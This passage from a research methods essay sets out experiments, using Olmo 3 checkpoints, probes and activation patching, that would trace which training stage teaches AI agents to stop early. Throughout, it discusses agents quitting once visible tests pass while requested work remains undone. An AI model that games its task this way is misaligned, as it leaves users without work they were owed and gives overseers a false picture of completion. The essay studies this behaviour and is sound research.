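Context length limits what researchers can test with these models. Olmo 3, which Ettinger and colleagues describe as their first long-context model, supports 65,000 tokens. Only the smallest workload band in *SkillHorizon* comes close to fitting, and low-progress stops were rare in that band. Open checkpoints may well stop early on smaller tasks than the commercial models in that benchmark do, but researchers cannot use this family to study a stopping hazard that rises only after 200,000 tokens.

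### What a jump at each stage suggests

| Early stops are common from | Likely source | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The base model | Lengths and endings of pretraining text | Instruction data in midtraining, or malformed commands counted as answers |
| SFT | Short or unfinished examples | The first real training on the end-of-turn token, or examples written by an RL-trained model |
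| DPO | Preferred responses that end sooner | A preferred style that tends to be brief |
| RL | Reward for trajectories that stop | Greater skill, which takes the agent to different points in the task |

DPO doesn't fit neatly into either inherited or reward-learned stopping. It trains the model to make one fixed response more likely relative to another, so the model learns from a judgement of quality, but nobody scores the attempts it makes during training. Experimenters should therefore report a jump in stopping at the DPO checkpoint separately. There is reason to expect one for Olmo 3 Instruct in ordinary chat, because limiting the length gap between responses in the DPO pairs made its chat answers shorter. Ettinger and colleagues say that RL then improved performance while keeping the "learned brevity". A concise answer can still be complete, so this doesn't amount to early stopping.

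Among the released models, RL-Zero and its base model give the cleanest comparison because only one training stage, RL, separates them. If the base model stops on 1 percent of a set of half-finished proofs and RL-Zero stops on 5 percent, the RL run produced the difference. In Think and Instruct, RL follows SFT and DPO, so it may amplify an ending that the model copied from an example.

However, the RL run adds its own prompts, prompt format and cap on response length as well as a reward. The RL-Zero variants help narrow down the cause because they share a base model and an RL method but were trained separately on maths, code, instruction following and a general mix. A rise in the code version alone would suggest that the code tasks or their reward caused it, rather than RL in general.

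A positive result would show that RL can teach a base model to stop early, but not that it did so in Think or in a commercial agent. A negative result would be even weaker evidence, because these RL runs rewarded single answers to problems with a checkable solution, whereas an agent that works for hours has many more chances to learn that stopping is rewarded.

### Where other behaviours change

Researchers have used released checkpoints to trace behaviours other than stopping. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared 13 Olmo 3 checkpoints, each with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks. They measured diversity by sampling 16 answers to each prompt, converting each answer into a vector that represents its meaning, and averaging the distances between the vectors. The changes below are percentages of the base model's diversity.

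| Line | Change at SFT | Change at DPO | Change at RL | Left at the end |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | no such stage | no such stage | −7 | 93 |

Think and Instruct were trained with the same three methods, but nearly all of Think's diversity loss came at SFT, while Instruct also lost a good deal at DPO. A finding that DPO reduces diversity in one model may therefore not hold for another trained on different data. The same should apply to stopping, so there may be no general answer to whether SFT or RL causes it.

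The figure for Instruct at SFT is misleading because Instruct-SFT didn't start from the base model. Karouzos and colleagues note that it was trained from Think-SFT, which had already lost 62 percent of the base model's diversity. The Instruct SFT stage raised diversity by 24 points from Think-SFT's level. An experimenter who compared stop hazards with the base model's in the same way could attribute a stopping habit to Instruct's training examples when those examples had reduced it.

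Averages over tasks can also hide which training stage had the most effect. On GSM8K, which contains school maths problems, DPO increased Instruct's diversity by 21 points and RL then reduced it by 37. On CRUXEval, which asks what a piece of code will output, DPO reduced diversity by 63 points and RL by only 3. A stopping study should therefore report each task separately, especially if some tasks resemble the ones used in RL and others don't.

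RL-Zero kept most of its diversity, but on many tasks little else about it had changed either. The base model answered 56 percent of the GSM8K problems correctly on the first attempt, and the six RL-Zero versions scored between 50 and 61 percent, compared with 93 percent for Think. An RL run that barely changes the skill it was meant to improve is a poor test of how RL affects stopping. The code model with longer RL is more informative. It solved 66.5 percent of the HumanEval programming problems on the first attempt, compared with 2.7 percent for the shorter run, and its answers there were about as varied as the base model's. Before experimenters interpret an unchanged stop hazard, they should check that the RL had an effect on the tasks and prompt format they are using.

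Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether writing out reasoning caused the loss of diversity, by making the Think models skip it. They report that diversity didn't recover on any task, but in their table, Think-SFT's diversity score on CNN/DailyMail news summaries rose from 0.083 to 0.249 without reasoning, close to the base model's 0.279. The summaries also became much worse. Since reasoning first can evidently affect diversity, comparisons of stopping between Think and Instruct should include Think with its reasoning suppressed.

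In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) studied choice under risk, for example between a certain 3,500 and an 80 percent chance of 5,000. They fitted each model's choices with a formula in which $\sigma = 1$ means risk neutrality. When the prompt gave the odds, $\sigma$ was 0.88 for Instruct after SFT, after DPO and after RL. For the 7B Think model, it was 1.27 after SFT and 1.33 after both later stages. The two models already differed after SFT, and Ge and colleagues suggest that this initial stage may be the main source of the difference.

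They call this a hypothesis, and the evidence for it is thin. They tested neither the base model nor RL-Zero, and used only three pairs of gambles. When the prompt gave a history of past payoffs instead of the odds, later training stages seemed to matter more. The 7B Think model's decisiveness about gains, another fitted parameter, went from 22 after SFT to 1,000 after DPO, the highest value the fit allowed. Which stage seems responsible can therefore depend on how the task presents its information, which is a reason to vary both context and checkpoint in the same experiment.

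Results for a writing habit are more consistent. *Not X, but When* (Peng, Jing and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 12 checkpoints from five model families, including Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, used a Mandarin construction that rejects one idea to assert another. The construction became more frequent at SFT in all five families, and again at DPO in both families with a DPO checkpoint. In the preference data, the preferred answers contained it more often than the rejected ones, by 14.7 percent for Tülu 3 and 26.5 percent for OLMo 2.

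A stopping study should check the training data as Peng and colleagues did, since this takes little effort. If early stops rise at DPO, the experimenter can count the preference pairs in which only the preferred response leaves requested work undone. Peng and colleagues call their evidence observational and say that only controlled retraining could show which stage or data caused the rise in the behavior they studied. They also found that behavior to be much rarer in the open checkpoints than in five commercial models. Early stopping could be similarly rare in open checkpoints, leaving little for a checkpoint comparison to trace.

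Laubrock asked models whether people or AI had written German texts, and found that post-training made their answers worse on average. In the two models with a checkpoint for each stage, the change came at SFT. He then added 2,000 correctly labelled judgements of news texts to the fine-tuning data. The answers improved on newspaper and textbook passages but were reversed on chat messages. Laubrock also cites Heidari and colleagues (2026), who found that the base model already represented that it was being evaluated, and that this representation was stronger after SFT.

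None of these studies measured when models stop. Karouzos and colleagues report answer lengths for each task, but only averaged over all 13 models, so readers can't compare lengths between training stages. Ge and colleagues cut every output off at 1,024 tokens and dropped trials without a valid choice. Both choices would hide differences in stopping.

SFT is prominent in all of this work, so it is a reasonable first explanation to test for stopping too, although the analogy is weak. RL can affect stopping much more directly than it can affect the use of a Mandarin figure of speech, which has no direct connection with a score for correct answers. When an agent stops determines the work that the score is based on.

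### Continuing the same half-finished run

A base model may fail at an agent task long before it reaches the stops the experiment is meant to study. If each turn had a 5 percent chance of containing a fatal formatting error, only about 0.6 percent of runs would reach turn 100. Those runs would be unusual, so we would learn little from comparing them with ordinary runs from a finished model.

Shared prefixes avoid this problem. In the experiments on context, one model continued the same saved run under different conditions. Here, different checkpoints continue it under the same conditions:

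1. Save runs from many tasks at points where a known amount of work remains, and restore the files as well as the text for each continuation.
2. Ask every checkpoint to continue each saved run several times, for perhaps ten turns.
3. Record whether it stops, issues a valid command, issues a malformed one or hits a limit.
4. Compare the checkpoints within each saved run, then average over the runs.

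Comparing eight checkpoints on 40 saved runs, with five continuations per run from each checkpoint, takes 1,600 short continuations. This uses much less compute than 1,600 full runs, but continuations of the same saved run resemble one another, so they provide less information than independent ones.

The two kinds of test answer different questions. Let $s$ be a situation in which work remains, $d_k(s)$ the average number of times per run that checkpoint $k$ gets into that situation, and $h_k(s)$ its chance of stopping there. The share of its runs that end in an early stop is

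$$E_k = \sum_s d_k(s)\, h_k(s).$$

Complete runs measure $E_k$. Shared prefixes measure $h_k(s)$ in situations that the experimenter has chosen.

Suppose the visible tests of a coding task can pass while half the specification is unimplemented. The SFT checkpoint reaches that state in 20 percent of its runs, and the RL checkpoint, which is better at programming, reaches it in 60 percent. Both stop there half the time. Early stops therefore rise from 10 to 30 percent of complete runs, but the two checkpoints stop at the same rate when they continue from the same partial runs. RL has made the agent more likely to reach a state where it might stop early, but no more likely to stop once there. An experimenter who had only the complete runs would probably conclude that reward had taught the model to stop early.

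A drawback of using a shared prefix is that at most one of the checkpoints wrote it. The others have to continue from unfamiliar phrasing and perhaps a plan they wouldn't have produced. A checkpoint might stop because it can't interpret the earlier steps, or keep going because a model that tends to continue longer wrote the prefix.

*Same Targets, Different Computation* (Zhou, 2026) gives some evidence of how large this problem is. Zhou had a base model and its instruction-tuned version continue the same GSM8K solutions until they predicted different next tokens. He then inserted one token or the other and let the instruction-tuned model finish the solution. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct got 74.9 percent of the answers right after its own token and 71.7 percent after the base model's. If one token from another model can lower accuracy by about three points, a hundred turns from another model could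 have a large effect.

In another test, it made almost no difference which model wrote the earlier text. Zhou measured how much the changes in a model's later layers depend on the changes in its earlier ones, and got 1.49 logits (units of the model's raw token scores) after text from the base model and 1.51 after text from the instruction-tuned one. This makes that measurement more credible, but it isn't evidence about stopping.

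The best remedy is to have every checkpoint continue runs written by several models. The SFT checkpoint, the RL checkpoint and a model from another family each write a third of the saved runs. If the RL checkpoint stops more often than the SFT checkpoint no matter which model wrote the run, authorship doesn't explain the difference. If each stops more often on runs the other wrote, reading another model's text is probably part of the cause. A program could also write some of the runs as commands and results with no commentary, so that the text isn't in any checkpoint's style. Most of an agent's context is already tool output, which no model wrote.

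Long prefixes also have a selection problem. A run can be saved at turn 100 only if the model that generated it didn't stop in the first 99 turns, so the run may come from an easy task or contain an unusually persistent plan. The comparison between checkpoints is still fair because they all receive the same text, but the average stopping hazard may be too low. Saving runs at several early points as well as late ones would show whether the results depend on this selection.

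### Base models and tool formats

If the harness treats any text without a valid command as a final answer, a base model that garbles a command appears to have stopped early. SFT then appears to correct early stopping when it has only taught the model the command format. The difference in skill between checkpoints can be large. In Karouzos and colleagues' tests, the Olmo 3 base model solved 1.6 percent of the HumanEval problems on the first attempt, and the final Instruct model solved 81.2 percent.

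The simplest remedy is for the harness to answer a malformed command with an error message and count it separately. A stronger one is to restrict the model's output to valid commands and calls to the finish tool. This removes formatting errors but also forces the model to choose one of these when it might otherwise have written something else, so the experimenter should report how often the restriction changed the output. A base model can also assign low probability to the first tokens of the finish call merely because the tool's name is unfamiliar. Testing two or three names would help detect this.

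Examples in the prompt can teach a base model the format, but a complete example run also teaches it how long a run should be. If the example ends after six commands, the model may also stop after six. Excerpts from the middle of runs avoid this, and the saved run itself often contains enough valid commands to show the format.

Some tasks need no tools. For example, a checkpoint can write a manual with 40 required sections as a single document, and the experimenter can count the sections it completes. This kind of task is a fairer test of a base model because it resembles ordinary text, but it may miss a habit that appears only when the model works as an agent.

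Prompt format can also confound the comparison, so the experimenter should give every checkpoint the same plain transcript and then repeat the test with each checkpoint's usual format. RL-Zero and its base model should both also be tested with the format used in the RL run. The stopping hazard should include every token that makes the software halt. Otherwise, a checkpoint that has only switched from one stop token to another can appear to have become more persistent.

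Sampling settings can also create a false difference between checkpoints. Karouzos and colleagues used the same settings for every model, although the base model's recommended settings were different. They found that the shared settings lowered the base model's diversity by 11 percent, far less than the 62 percent lost at SFT. A stopping study could run the same check, or avoid sampling by reading the stop probability directly.

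### What the base model has already learned

Olmo 3's midtraining data included instructions and reasoning traces, so a habit of ending with a tidy summary could come from that data and be mistaken for an effect of pretraining. Both RL-Zero and its base model were trained on this data, so it can't by itself explain a difference between them. The model could still have learned from it the kind of ending that RL later rewards.

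Ettinger and colleagues released the intermediate checkpoints, so experimenters can study midtraining separately. They can compare the checkpoints from the end of pretraining and the end of midtraining, using documents or shared prefixes short enough for both to handle. If the stopping hazard jumps between the two, they can search the public midtraining data for short answers and closing summaries.

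Context extension can also confound the comparison. Olmo 3 was trained on another 50 billion tokens at 7B and 100 billion at 32B to handle longer texts, which could lower the stopping hazard late in a run. Comparing a checkpoint from before the extension with a finished chat model would mix any such change with the effects of post-training, so the right baseline for SFT or RL-Zero is the base model after the extension. Comparisons across model families with different context windows should keep every run comfortably within the shortest window.

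### Stages that build on one another

Each stage starts from the previous stage's checkpoint, so the change after RL is the effect of RL on a model that has already had SFT and DPO. Suppose SFT teaches a model to write "the core features now work" and RL then teaches it to stop after that sentence. Early stops would increase sharply after RL, but RL might have had no effect without the SFT examples. Conversely, if SFT has already taught a model to stop at nearly every opportunity, RL can add few early stops, even if its reward favours stopping.

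Zhou does not treat Tülu's stages as a causal breakdown because each checkpoint builds on the previous one. The same caution applies to every checkpoint chain in the table above.

Families with different training sequences offer a partial remedy. RL comes directly after the base model in RL-Zero, after SFT in Apertus 1.5 and after DPO in Think. If the hazard rose at RL in all three, RL's position in the sequence would be unlikely to explain the rise. The families also differ in their data, so a disagreement between them would be hard to interpret, although RL-Zero and Think share a base model.

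Comparing Tülu 3 with Tülu 2 and Zephyr, which had no RL stage, can test whether a model needs RL to learn to stop early. If those two models stop early as often as Tülu 3 does after RL, Tülu 3's RL stage isn't necessary for the behaviour. A fuller answer would require training the same base model with and without each training stage, and with the stages in a different order.

### Teachers trained by RL

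The most serious problem with attributing stopping behavior to SFT is that another model often wrote the training examples. According to Karouzos and colleagues, the Think line learned from about 2.3 million reasoning traces by two teachers, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Both teachers had been trained with RL. If RL taught them to stop as soon as an answer looked good enough, their traces contain that habit, and Think-SFT can copy it without receiving any reward itself.

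A jump in stopping at SFT would then mean that the student inherited behavior its teacher learned from reward. Replacing or filtering the SFT examples could change that behavior, even though reward was the original cause, but changing the student's RL would not. The Instruct line has the same problem, because some of its examples came from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, which are also post-trained models.

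Both of Think's teachers have public weights, so an experimenter can give them the same saved runs. If Think-SFT stops in the same places as its teachers, and the base model doesn't, imitation is the likely explanation. The test can be more specific where the two teachers behave differently. Suppose QwQ-32B tends to stop after the visible tests pass and R1 tends to run one more check. If the training data records which teacher wrote each trace, the experimenter can test whether Think-SFT follows QwQ-32B on the kinds of task for which QwQ-32B supplied most of the examples. Agreement with the teachers is less informative when the work was nearly finished, because both teachers may also have been responding sensibly to the same features of the task.

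Finding the source of the teachers' habit would require comparing the teachers with their own base models. The habit could go back several generations if older models wrote some of the teachers' training examples. RL-Zero skips SFT, but the reasoning traces in its midtraining data may also have come from RL-trained models. For the Think line, the most direct test is to repeat SFT with the same prompts but with examples from writers that never had RL, and see whether the early stops disappear.

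## Examining the stop decision inside the network

With open weights, an experimenter can read a checkpoint's probability of stopping at each step without waiting for it to stop. They can also look for information inside the network that predicts when the model will stop, then alter it and see whether the model stops at a different point. Counting stops can miss a change in the per-step probability that has a large effect over a long run. It also can't show whether training gave the model a new signal or changed how it uses an existing one.

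### Reading the stop probability

A single pass over a saved run gives a checkpoint's chance of stopping at every position, with no sampling. The procedure is as follows:

1. Give each checkpoint the same saved runs, all with work remaining.
2. At each point where the run could end, add up the probabilities of all the tokens that would end it. Call the total $p$.
3. Convert the total to log-odds, $L = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$.
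4. Subtract the parent checkpoint's log-odds at the same point, and average the differences over many runs.

Suppose training raises the chance of stopping from 0.1 to 1 percent per turn. Over 200 turns, this raises the share of runs that stop from 18 to 87 percent. But if the experimenter samples 40 one-turn continuations, there is a 67 percent chance that none stops, even at the higher rate. Telling the two rates apart reliably would take roughly 1,000 samples per checkpoint.

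In log-odds, the same change is a rise from −6.9 to −4.6, about as large as a rise from 10 to 53 percent. Log-odds treat these changes alike because they follow the logits, the raw scores from which the software computes token probabilities. With a single stop token $s$ and logits $z$,

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = z_s - \ln\sum_{v \neq s} e^{z_v},$$

so adding 2.3 to the stop token's logit always adds 2.3 to the log-odds, whatever the starting probability.

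Another possible measure is the gap in probability between the stop token and the most probable other token. *ThinkBrake* (2025) uses such a gap to save computation, ending a model's reasoning early when the token that ends the reasoning becomes nearly as probable as the most probable token. The gap can mislead a study of ordinary sampled runs. If the stop token has a probability of 2 percent, the gap in log-probability is 0.7 when the most probable other token has 4 percent and 3.8 when it has 90 percent. With plain sampling, the hazard is 2 percent in both cases.

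### Where to take the reading

Whether an agent run ends depends on what the model does before the end-of-turn token, when it writes a command, calls the finish tool or does neither. The end-of-turn token itself is usually the wrong one to examine, because its probability is close to 1 at the end of every ordinary turn.

A call to a finish tool spans many tokens, $c_1, \dots, c_m$, and its probability after a history $h$ is the product of theirs:

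$$P(\text{call} \mid h) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} P(c_i \mid h, c_1, \dots, c_{i-1}).$$

Most of the uncertainty is usually at the first token where the finish tool's name differs from the other tools' names. Suppose a run ends when the model either calls the finish tool or takes a turn without a tool call. If the model opens a tool call 97 percent of the time and chooses the finish tool in 2 percent of those calls, the hazard for that turn is $0.03 + 0.97 \times 0.02$, or about 4.9 percent.

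When a model reasons before it acts, its choice to stop depends on reasoning it hasn't yet written, so measuring the stop probability takes an extra step. The experimenter can sample 20 passages of reasoning, read the stop probability after each, and average the results. This is much more precise than counting stops if the probability stays small after every passage, but hardly better if the reasoning nearly always determines the choice, so that each probability is close to 0 or 1.

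Signals of an ending can also appear abruptly. The model in *A Model with No Head and Many Thoughts* (2026) reasons in vectors instead of words and starts its answer when its current vector is similar enough to the end-of-thinking token's vector. In preliminary checks, the similarity (1 means the same direction) typically stayed below 0.2 during intermediate reasoning and rose sharply near the answer. The end-of-thinking token only marks the switch from reasoning to the answer, so it isn't a stop event. But if stop probabilities rise as suddenly, measuring them a few sentences too early would show almost no signal.

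The SFT, DPO and RL checkpoints usually share a stop token, so their readings are comparable. The base model may never have seen that token in training, so its reading should come from its end-of-document token on plain text. The later checkpoints can be compared with the base model on the end-of-document token, though chat training may have shifted probability away from it.

### A general push towards stopping

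Some fine-tuning formats avoid this mismatch between stop tokens. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) ended their training responses with the base model's own end-of-sequence token. They also tested how little it takes to make a base model behave like an assistant by multiplying the probabilities from Meta's Llama-2-7B by those from three handwritten rules. One rule slowly raises the probability of ending as the response gets longer. The others penalise repetition and change the probabilities of 15 words.

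A judge model preferred the combination's answers to those of an instruction-tuned Llama-2-7B 24.4 percent of the time, compared with 2.4 percent for the base model alone. The three rules acted together, so we can't tell how much the ending rule contributed. But none of them depends on what the user asked for or how much of it the model has done. RL might likewise make a model stop more often by raising the log-odds of stopping at every position, without teaching it anything about when work is finished.

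A regression can test for this. If $t$ is the number of turns so far and $r$ is the share of the work remaining, the experimenter can fit

$$L_{\text{after}} - L_{\text{before}} = a + b\,t + c\,r.$$

If $c$ is close to zero, training has pushed the model towards stopping regardless of progress. A negative $c$ means the push is weaker when more work remains, as it should be in a model learning to finish properly. A positive $c$ means the model has become especially likely to abandon work it has barely started.

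Post-training can also make a model's probabilities more extreme in general, which would distort these estimates. Laubrock asked models whether people or AI had written a text and found that the log-odds of their answers varied more between texts after post-training. The standard deviation within a class of texts was 0.21 to 0.53 in the base models and 0.61 to 2.89 in their post-trained versions.

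He addressed this by using a measure that depends only on how the model ranks the texts. For stopping, it would be the chance that a randomly chosen finished run has higher stop log-odds than a randomly chosen unfinished one. Multiplying all the log-odds by three or adding a constant to them doesn't change this figure. If it stays at 90 percent while the hazard rises, the model distinguishes finished from unfinished work as well as before but has become more likely to stop. If it falls to 60 percent, the model has lost much of its ability to tell the two apart.

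### Probing for a coming stop

Long before the stop token becomes probable, a model's internal state $h$ may contain information about when the model will stop. Researchers can test for this with a linear probe, which predicts a number from $h$ using a weighted sum, $\hat r = w^\top h + b$. The number can be how many tokens the model will still write or how much work remains.

Newman and colleagues' bracket experiment compared networks trained with and without an end token. They also trained a linear probe to predict, at each position, whether the string could end there. A string can end whenever every bracket is closed. At the training lengths, the probe was always right for both types of network. On strings ten times longer, it was right 90 to 97 percent of the time for networks trained with an end token and 92 to 100 percent for those trained without one.

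The second set of networks had no string endings in their training data, yet they contained nearly all the information needed to decide where a string may end. Predicting the next bracket requires the same information, because only an opening bracket can come next when none is open. A base language model could likewise learn to recognize finished work by predicting text, before any later training makes it stop there.

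In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on three instruction-tuned transformer language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, including Olmo 3 Instruct. One probe predicted the total length of a response from the model's state at the end of the prompt. On Llama 3.1 8B's answers to GSM8K maths problems, its average error was 42 tokens, compared with 59 for always guessing the median length. A predictor given only the prompt's length and word frequencies had an error of about 51 tokens, so roughly half of the probe's advantage over guessing the median could come from surface features of the question.

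Another probe predicted the remaining length at every position in the response. Its average error on the same problems was 37 tokens, compared with 44 for a countdown from the estimate at the end of the prompt. Across models and datasets, it beat the countdown by more than one token in 13 of 20 cases, so the state often contains newer information than the initial estimate. The probe lost most of its accuracy when Merzouk and colleagues shuffled the training lengths. In a check on the larger Qwen3-32B, with a single training run, the probe did even better relative to the median guess.

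The predicted length also rose by an average of 73 tokens when Qwen3-4B wrote "Wait" in its reasoning, and fell by about 1 at comparable positions. The model may be updating a forecast when it finds a mistake, or the probe may have learned only that more text tends to follow "Wait". The comparison doesn't rule out the second explanation, because the comparison positions contained other words. There were also only 55 such cases.

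### Remaining text and remaining work

How much more text a model will write is different from how much work it has left, and the two diverge when the model stops early. Suppose an agent has reviewed 11 of 81 pages and is about to stop. An accurate probe for remaining text would give a small number, because only a closing summary is left, while one for remaining work would give 70 pages.

The experimenter should therefore train both probes, taking the amount of remaining work from the files or database. If the work probe still gives 70 pages just before the stop, the information needed to continue was available in the network, and something else made the model stop. The model may not have used that information, though, because a probe shows only that it can be extracted. If the probe gives zero, the model has probably misjudged its progress.

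A work probe can succeed by measuring how long the run has lasted, because less work usually remains later in a run. In *Length Representations in Large Language Models*, Moon, Choi and colleagues (2025) showed that the number of tokens written so far is easy to predict from the activity of a model's second layer. In Llama-2-7B, a small neural network accounted for 95 to 99 percent of the variation in that number.

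Forecasts of total length seem to appear deeper in the network. *LARFT* (2026), which describes a method for training models to follow length instructions, predicted a response's final length from the state at its first token. The prediction was nearly useless in the shallow layers and improved sharply around layer 10. A probe that already works in layer 2 is therefore more likely to be measuring the length so far. Depth is only a rough guide, though. A safer method is to test whether the probe can distinguish paired runs that have the same length so far but different amounts of work left.

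A probe can also predict stops from the topic of a run. If database migrations often end in early stops, a probe trained on many kinds of run can predict stops by recognising SQL. Holding out whole tasks, as Laubrock held out whole groups of related texts, prevents the probe from scoring well because it was trained on the test tasks. The probe should also outperform a classifier given only the words of the transcript. In Laubrock's tests on short chat messages, a word-frequency classifier separated human from AI text better than the typical probe did.

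Even a probe that passes these tests may fail on another kind of work. Laubrock applied probes trained on newspaper text to the chat messages, and in several models the probes ranked human and AI texts in reverse order. A stop probe trained on coding runs could similarly give reversed scores on research tasks, where a result may look final because the model has read very little.

Truncated runs are also a problem because nobody knows how much more the model would have written. Merzouk and colleagues excluded all responses that reached 1,024 tokens, which removed 31 to 38 percent of Llama's responses on the dataset with the longest reasoning. Excluding such runs in a study of agents would discard the most persistent ones. An experimenter can instead predict whether the model stops within the next five turns, since any run that lasts that long can be labeled.

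### Moving the stop

If a probe finds information that the model uses to decide when to stop, changing that information should change when the model stops. *Halting in Recurrent Sequence Models* (Dräger, 2026) demonstrates this cleanly in small recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and carry all their information about earlier tokens in a single hidden state. The networks had to copy a sequence of eight symbols two, three or four times and then produce an end token.

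While the network is copying, the end token's score stays below that of the best content token, but the hidden state already reflects how many steps remain. The state after two of four copies is nearly the same as the state after one of three, when there are also two copies left. The distance between these states is about a sixth of the distance between states that are one copy apart.

Dräger used this to shorten the output. From a set of example sequences, he estimated a transformation that turns a state with $n$ copies left into the corresponding state with $n-1$ left. He then applied it to the state at the boundary between two copies in new sequences and let the unchanged network continue.

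| Change to the hidden state | Ended at the intended step | Copied symbols correct | Whole output correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fitted transformation | 99.5% | 99.4% | 94.4% |
| Average change for the same count and copy | 82.9% | 97.6% | 72.8% |
| Transformation fitted to shuffled target states | 45.6% | 4.9% | 0.0% |
| Transformation fitted with the average state as input | 52.0% | 4.6% | 0.0% |

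The end token appeared one copy earlier, and in 94.4 percent of new cases the whole shortened output was correct. The edits in the last two rows ended the output at the intended step about half the time but wrecked the content, so it isn't enough to check that the stop moved. An edit that makes an agent stop early is informative only if the agent was still working competently up to that point.

He also trained linear state-space models, another recurrent design. When he added a fixed direction to the state, scaled according to the number of copies wanted, the models stopped at the right time in 91 to 98 percent of tests. The method also produced five copies, one more than in training, but failed at six. Random directions of the same size almost never worked, so the effect depends on the particular direction.

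These networks differ greatly from an agent. They receive an explicit count, and their sequences have a fixed length, so the amount of text left and the amount of work left are the same. A transformer can also attend to earlier positions, so later layers and tokens may restore what an edit removed from one state. Transplanting a single state may therefore have very little effect in a language model, even though it determines everything in Dräger's recurrent networks.

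Some evidence suggests that similar edits work in transformers. Merzouk and colleagues added their probe's direction to one layer of Llama 3.1 8B while it solved GSM8K problems. The average response ranged from 155 to 283 tokens, depending on the size and sign of the addition, compared with 227 without it. Moon and colleagues changed the length of one-sentence summaries by multiplying the activity of a few length-related units in the second layer. The effect was most consistent when the prompt gave detailed length instructions. Changing the units least related to length made no significant difference.

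Neither result isolates a decision to stop. Merzouk and colleagues ran no random-direction control and didn't measure whether the steered answers were correct. A solution that is 30 percent shorter may contain the same steps in fewer words, or may omit some. For an agent, the experimenter should count completed requirements as well as tokens. If steering halves the length of each message but the agent still reviews all 81 pages, the agent is writing less per page. Steering has changed when the agent stops if it quits after 40 pages with messages of the same length as before.

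Blocking the stop token is a cruder intervention, and Newman and colleagues found a problem with it. They trained networks to turn short instructions into sequences of actions, then tested them on longer sequences with the end token's probability set to zero. Networks trained with an end token still did up to 40 percent worse than those trained without one, though the difference was less consistent in translation. Once the end token had become the likeliest choice, the networks' hidden states stopped changing, even though they could not produce it. An agent that produces nonsense after the experimenter blocks its stop token may therefore have been able to do the work before stopping became its likeliest choice.

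### An inherited signal with a new use

A signal can exist in the base model but begin to affect stopping only later in training. Laubrock found a similar gap between signal and behaviour when he asked models whether negated statements were true, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." In the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus 1.5, a linear probe separated the true statements from the false ones perfectly. But OLMo 2's answers reflected little of this information, and Apertus tended to rank the statements the wrong way round. After SFT, OLMo 2's answers were much better and Apertus's were perfect, while the probes remained perfect throughout.

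The networks already contained the information, and supervised fine-tuning changed how their answers depended on it. In one experiment, fine-tuning on labelled news texts improved a model's judgements of some texts but reversed its judgements of chat messages. Its answers on the chats correlated at 0.68 with a probe for news authorship in the original base model, compared with 0.04 when the labels were random. Training had connected the model's answers to an existing signal, which the model then also used on the chats, where it led to wrong answers.

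The same could happen to stopping. Suppose a base model represents how finished a piece of work looks, with a value $s$ between 0 and 1, and its stop log-odds are $-7 + s$. RL then rewards stopping on tasks where work that looks finished usually is finished, and the log-odds become $-7 + 5s$. If a half-implemented program with passing tests has $s = 0.8$, the chance of stopping there rises from 0.2 to 4.7 percent per turn, although a probe for $s$ gives the same value before and after RL. The model inherited the signal from pretraining but learned from reward to rely on it more when stopping, so finding the signal in the base model doesn't show that pretraining caused the early stops.

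Post-training may also strengthen the effect of a number stated in the prompt. Laubrock told models that either 20 or 80 percent of the texts in a study came from AI. An ideal observer's log-odds that a text came from AI would shift by 2.8 between the two conditions. The shift was 0.2 to 1.4 in the base models and 3.7 to 10.9 in five of the six post-trained models, partly because their log-odds were more extreme in general. A budget display is also a stated number, so the same display might trigger more stops after post-training.

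None of this work concerns stopping, and Laubrock found these changes mostly at SFT. But Hewitt and colleagues' results are consistent with the same account of post-training. When they trained base models on responses without the instructions that prompted them, the models still learned to follow instructions, and a judge preferred their answers to those of ordinary instruction-tuned models about 43 percent of the time. The base models must already have connected instructions with suitable responses. No one has yet tested whether RL connects existing signals to stopping in the same way.

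### Transplanting states between checkpoints

Activation patching can show where a change in stopping lies. The experimenter copies internal states from one checkpoint into another while both process the same text:

1. Choose saved runs with work remaining on which the RL checkpoint has much higher stop log-odds than its parent.
2. Run both checkpoints on the text and store their states at every layer and position.
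3. Run the parent again, replacing its states at one layer and one group of positions with those of the RL checkpoint, and read the stop log-odds.
4. Repeat in the other direction, and for other layers and positions.

If the parent's log-odds are −7, the RL checkpoint's are −3 and the patched parent's are −4, the patch has transferred 75 percent of the difference. In an agent run, it is useful to group positions into the task description, the tool results, any budget notice and the text just before the choice. If patching the states at the budget notice transfers most of the difference, RL has probably changed how the model processes the notice. If only patching the last few positions does so, RL more likely changed how the model uses information it had already extracted.

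Both patterns occurred in Laubrock's study of negated statements. In all four models he tested, the improvement lay at the positions after the statement from about the middle of the network onward. The models differed in earlier layers. Transplanting only the statement's own states at layer 12 of OLMo 2 transferred 82 percent of the improvement, while the same kind of transplant in Apertus never transferred more than 23 percent. SFT had therefore changed OLMo 2's representation of the statement as well as how the model used it, so an experimenter can't assume that inherited signals stay the same.

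Transplants can also produce behaviour that neither checkpoint has. In one of Laubrock's tests, Apertus's base model ranked human and AI texts somewhat better than chance, and its SFT checkpoint was at about chance. A hybrid with the SFT checkpoint's first eight layers and the base model's remaining layers scored clearly below chance. If a hybrid agent stops at once, that might be a similar artefact. Two useful controls are patching in states from a different run of the same length and checking that the hybrid still writes valid commands.

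A transplant at a late position also carries over everything that position has gathered from earlier text, so it shows that the difference is present at that layer, but not which computation produced it. It also can't show which part of the RL run, such as the reward or the cap on response length, caused the change.

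## Retraining with the reward or the examples changed

Transplanting internal states can locate a change in stopping, but only retraining can show which part of a training run produced it, because the other designs leave the training history unchanged. The experimenter trains several copies of one checkpoint identically, except for one change to the reward or the examples, and compares how often they stop early. Any difference between the copies must come from that change or from chance.

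The term can belong to the reward, which tests for reward-learned stopping, or to the supervised examples, which tests for inherited stopping.

### How a reward can favour stopping

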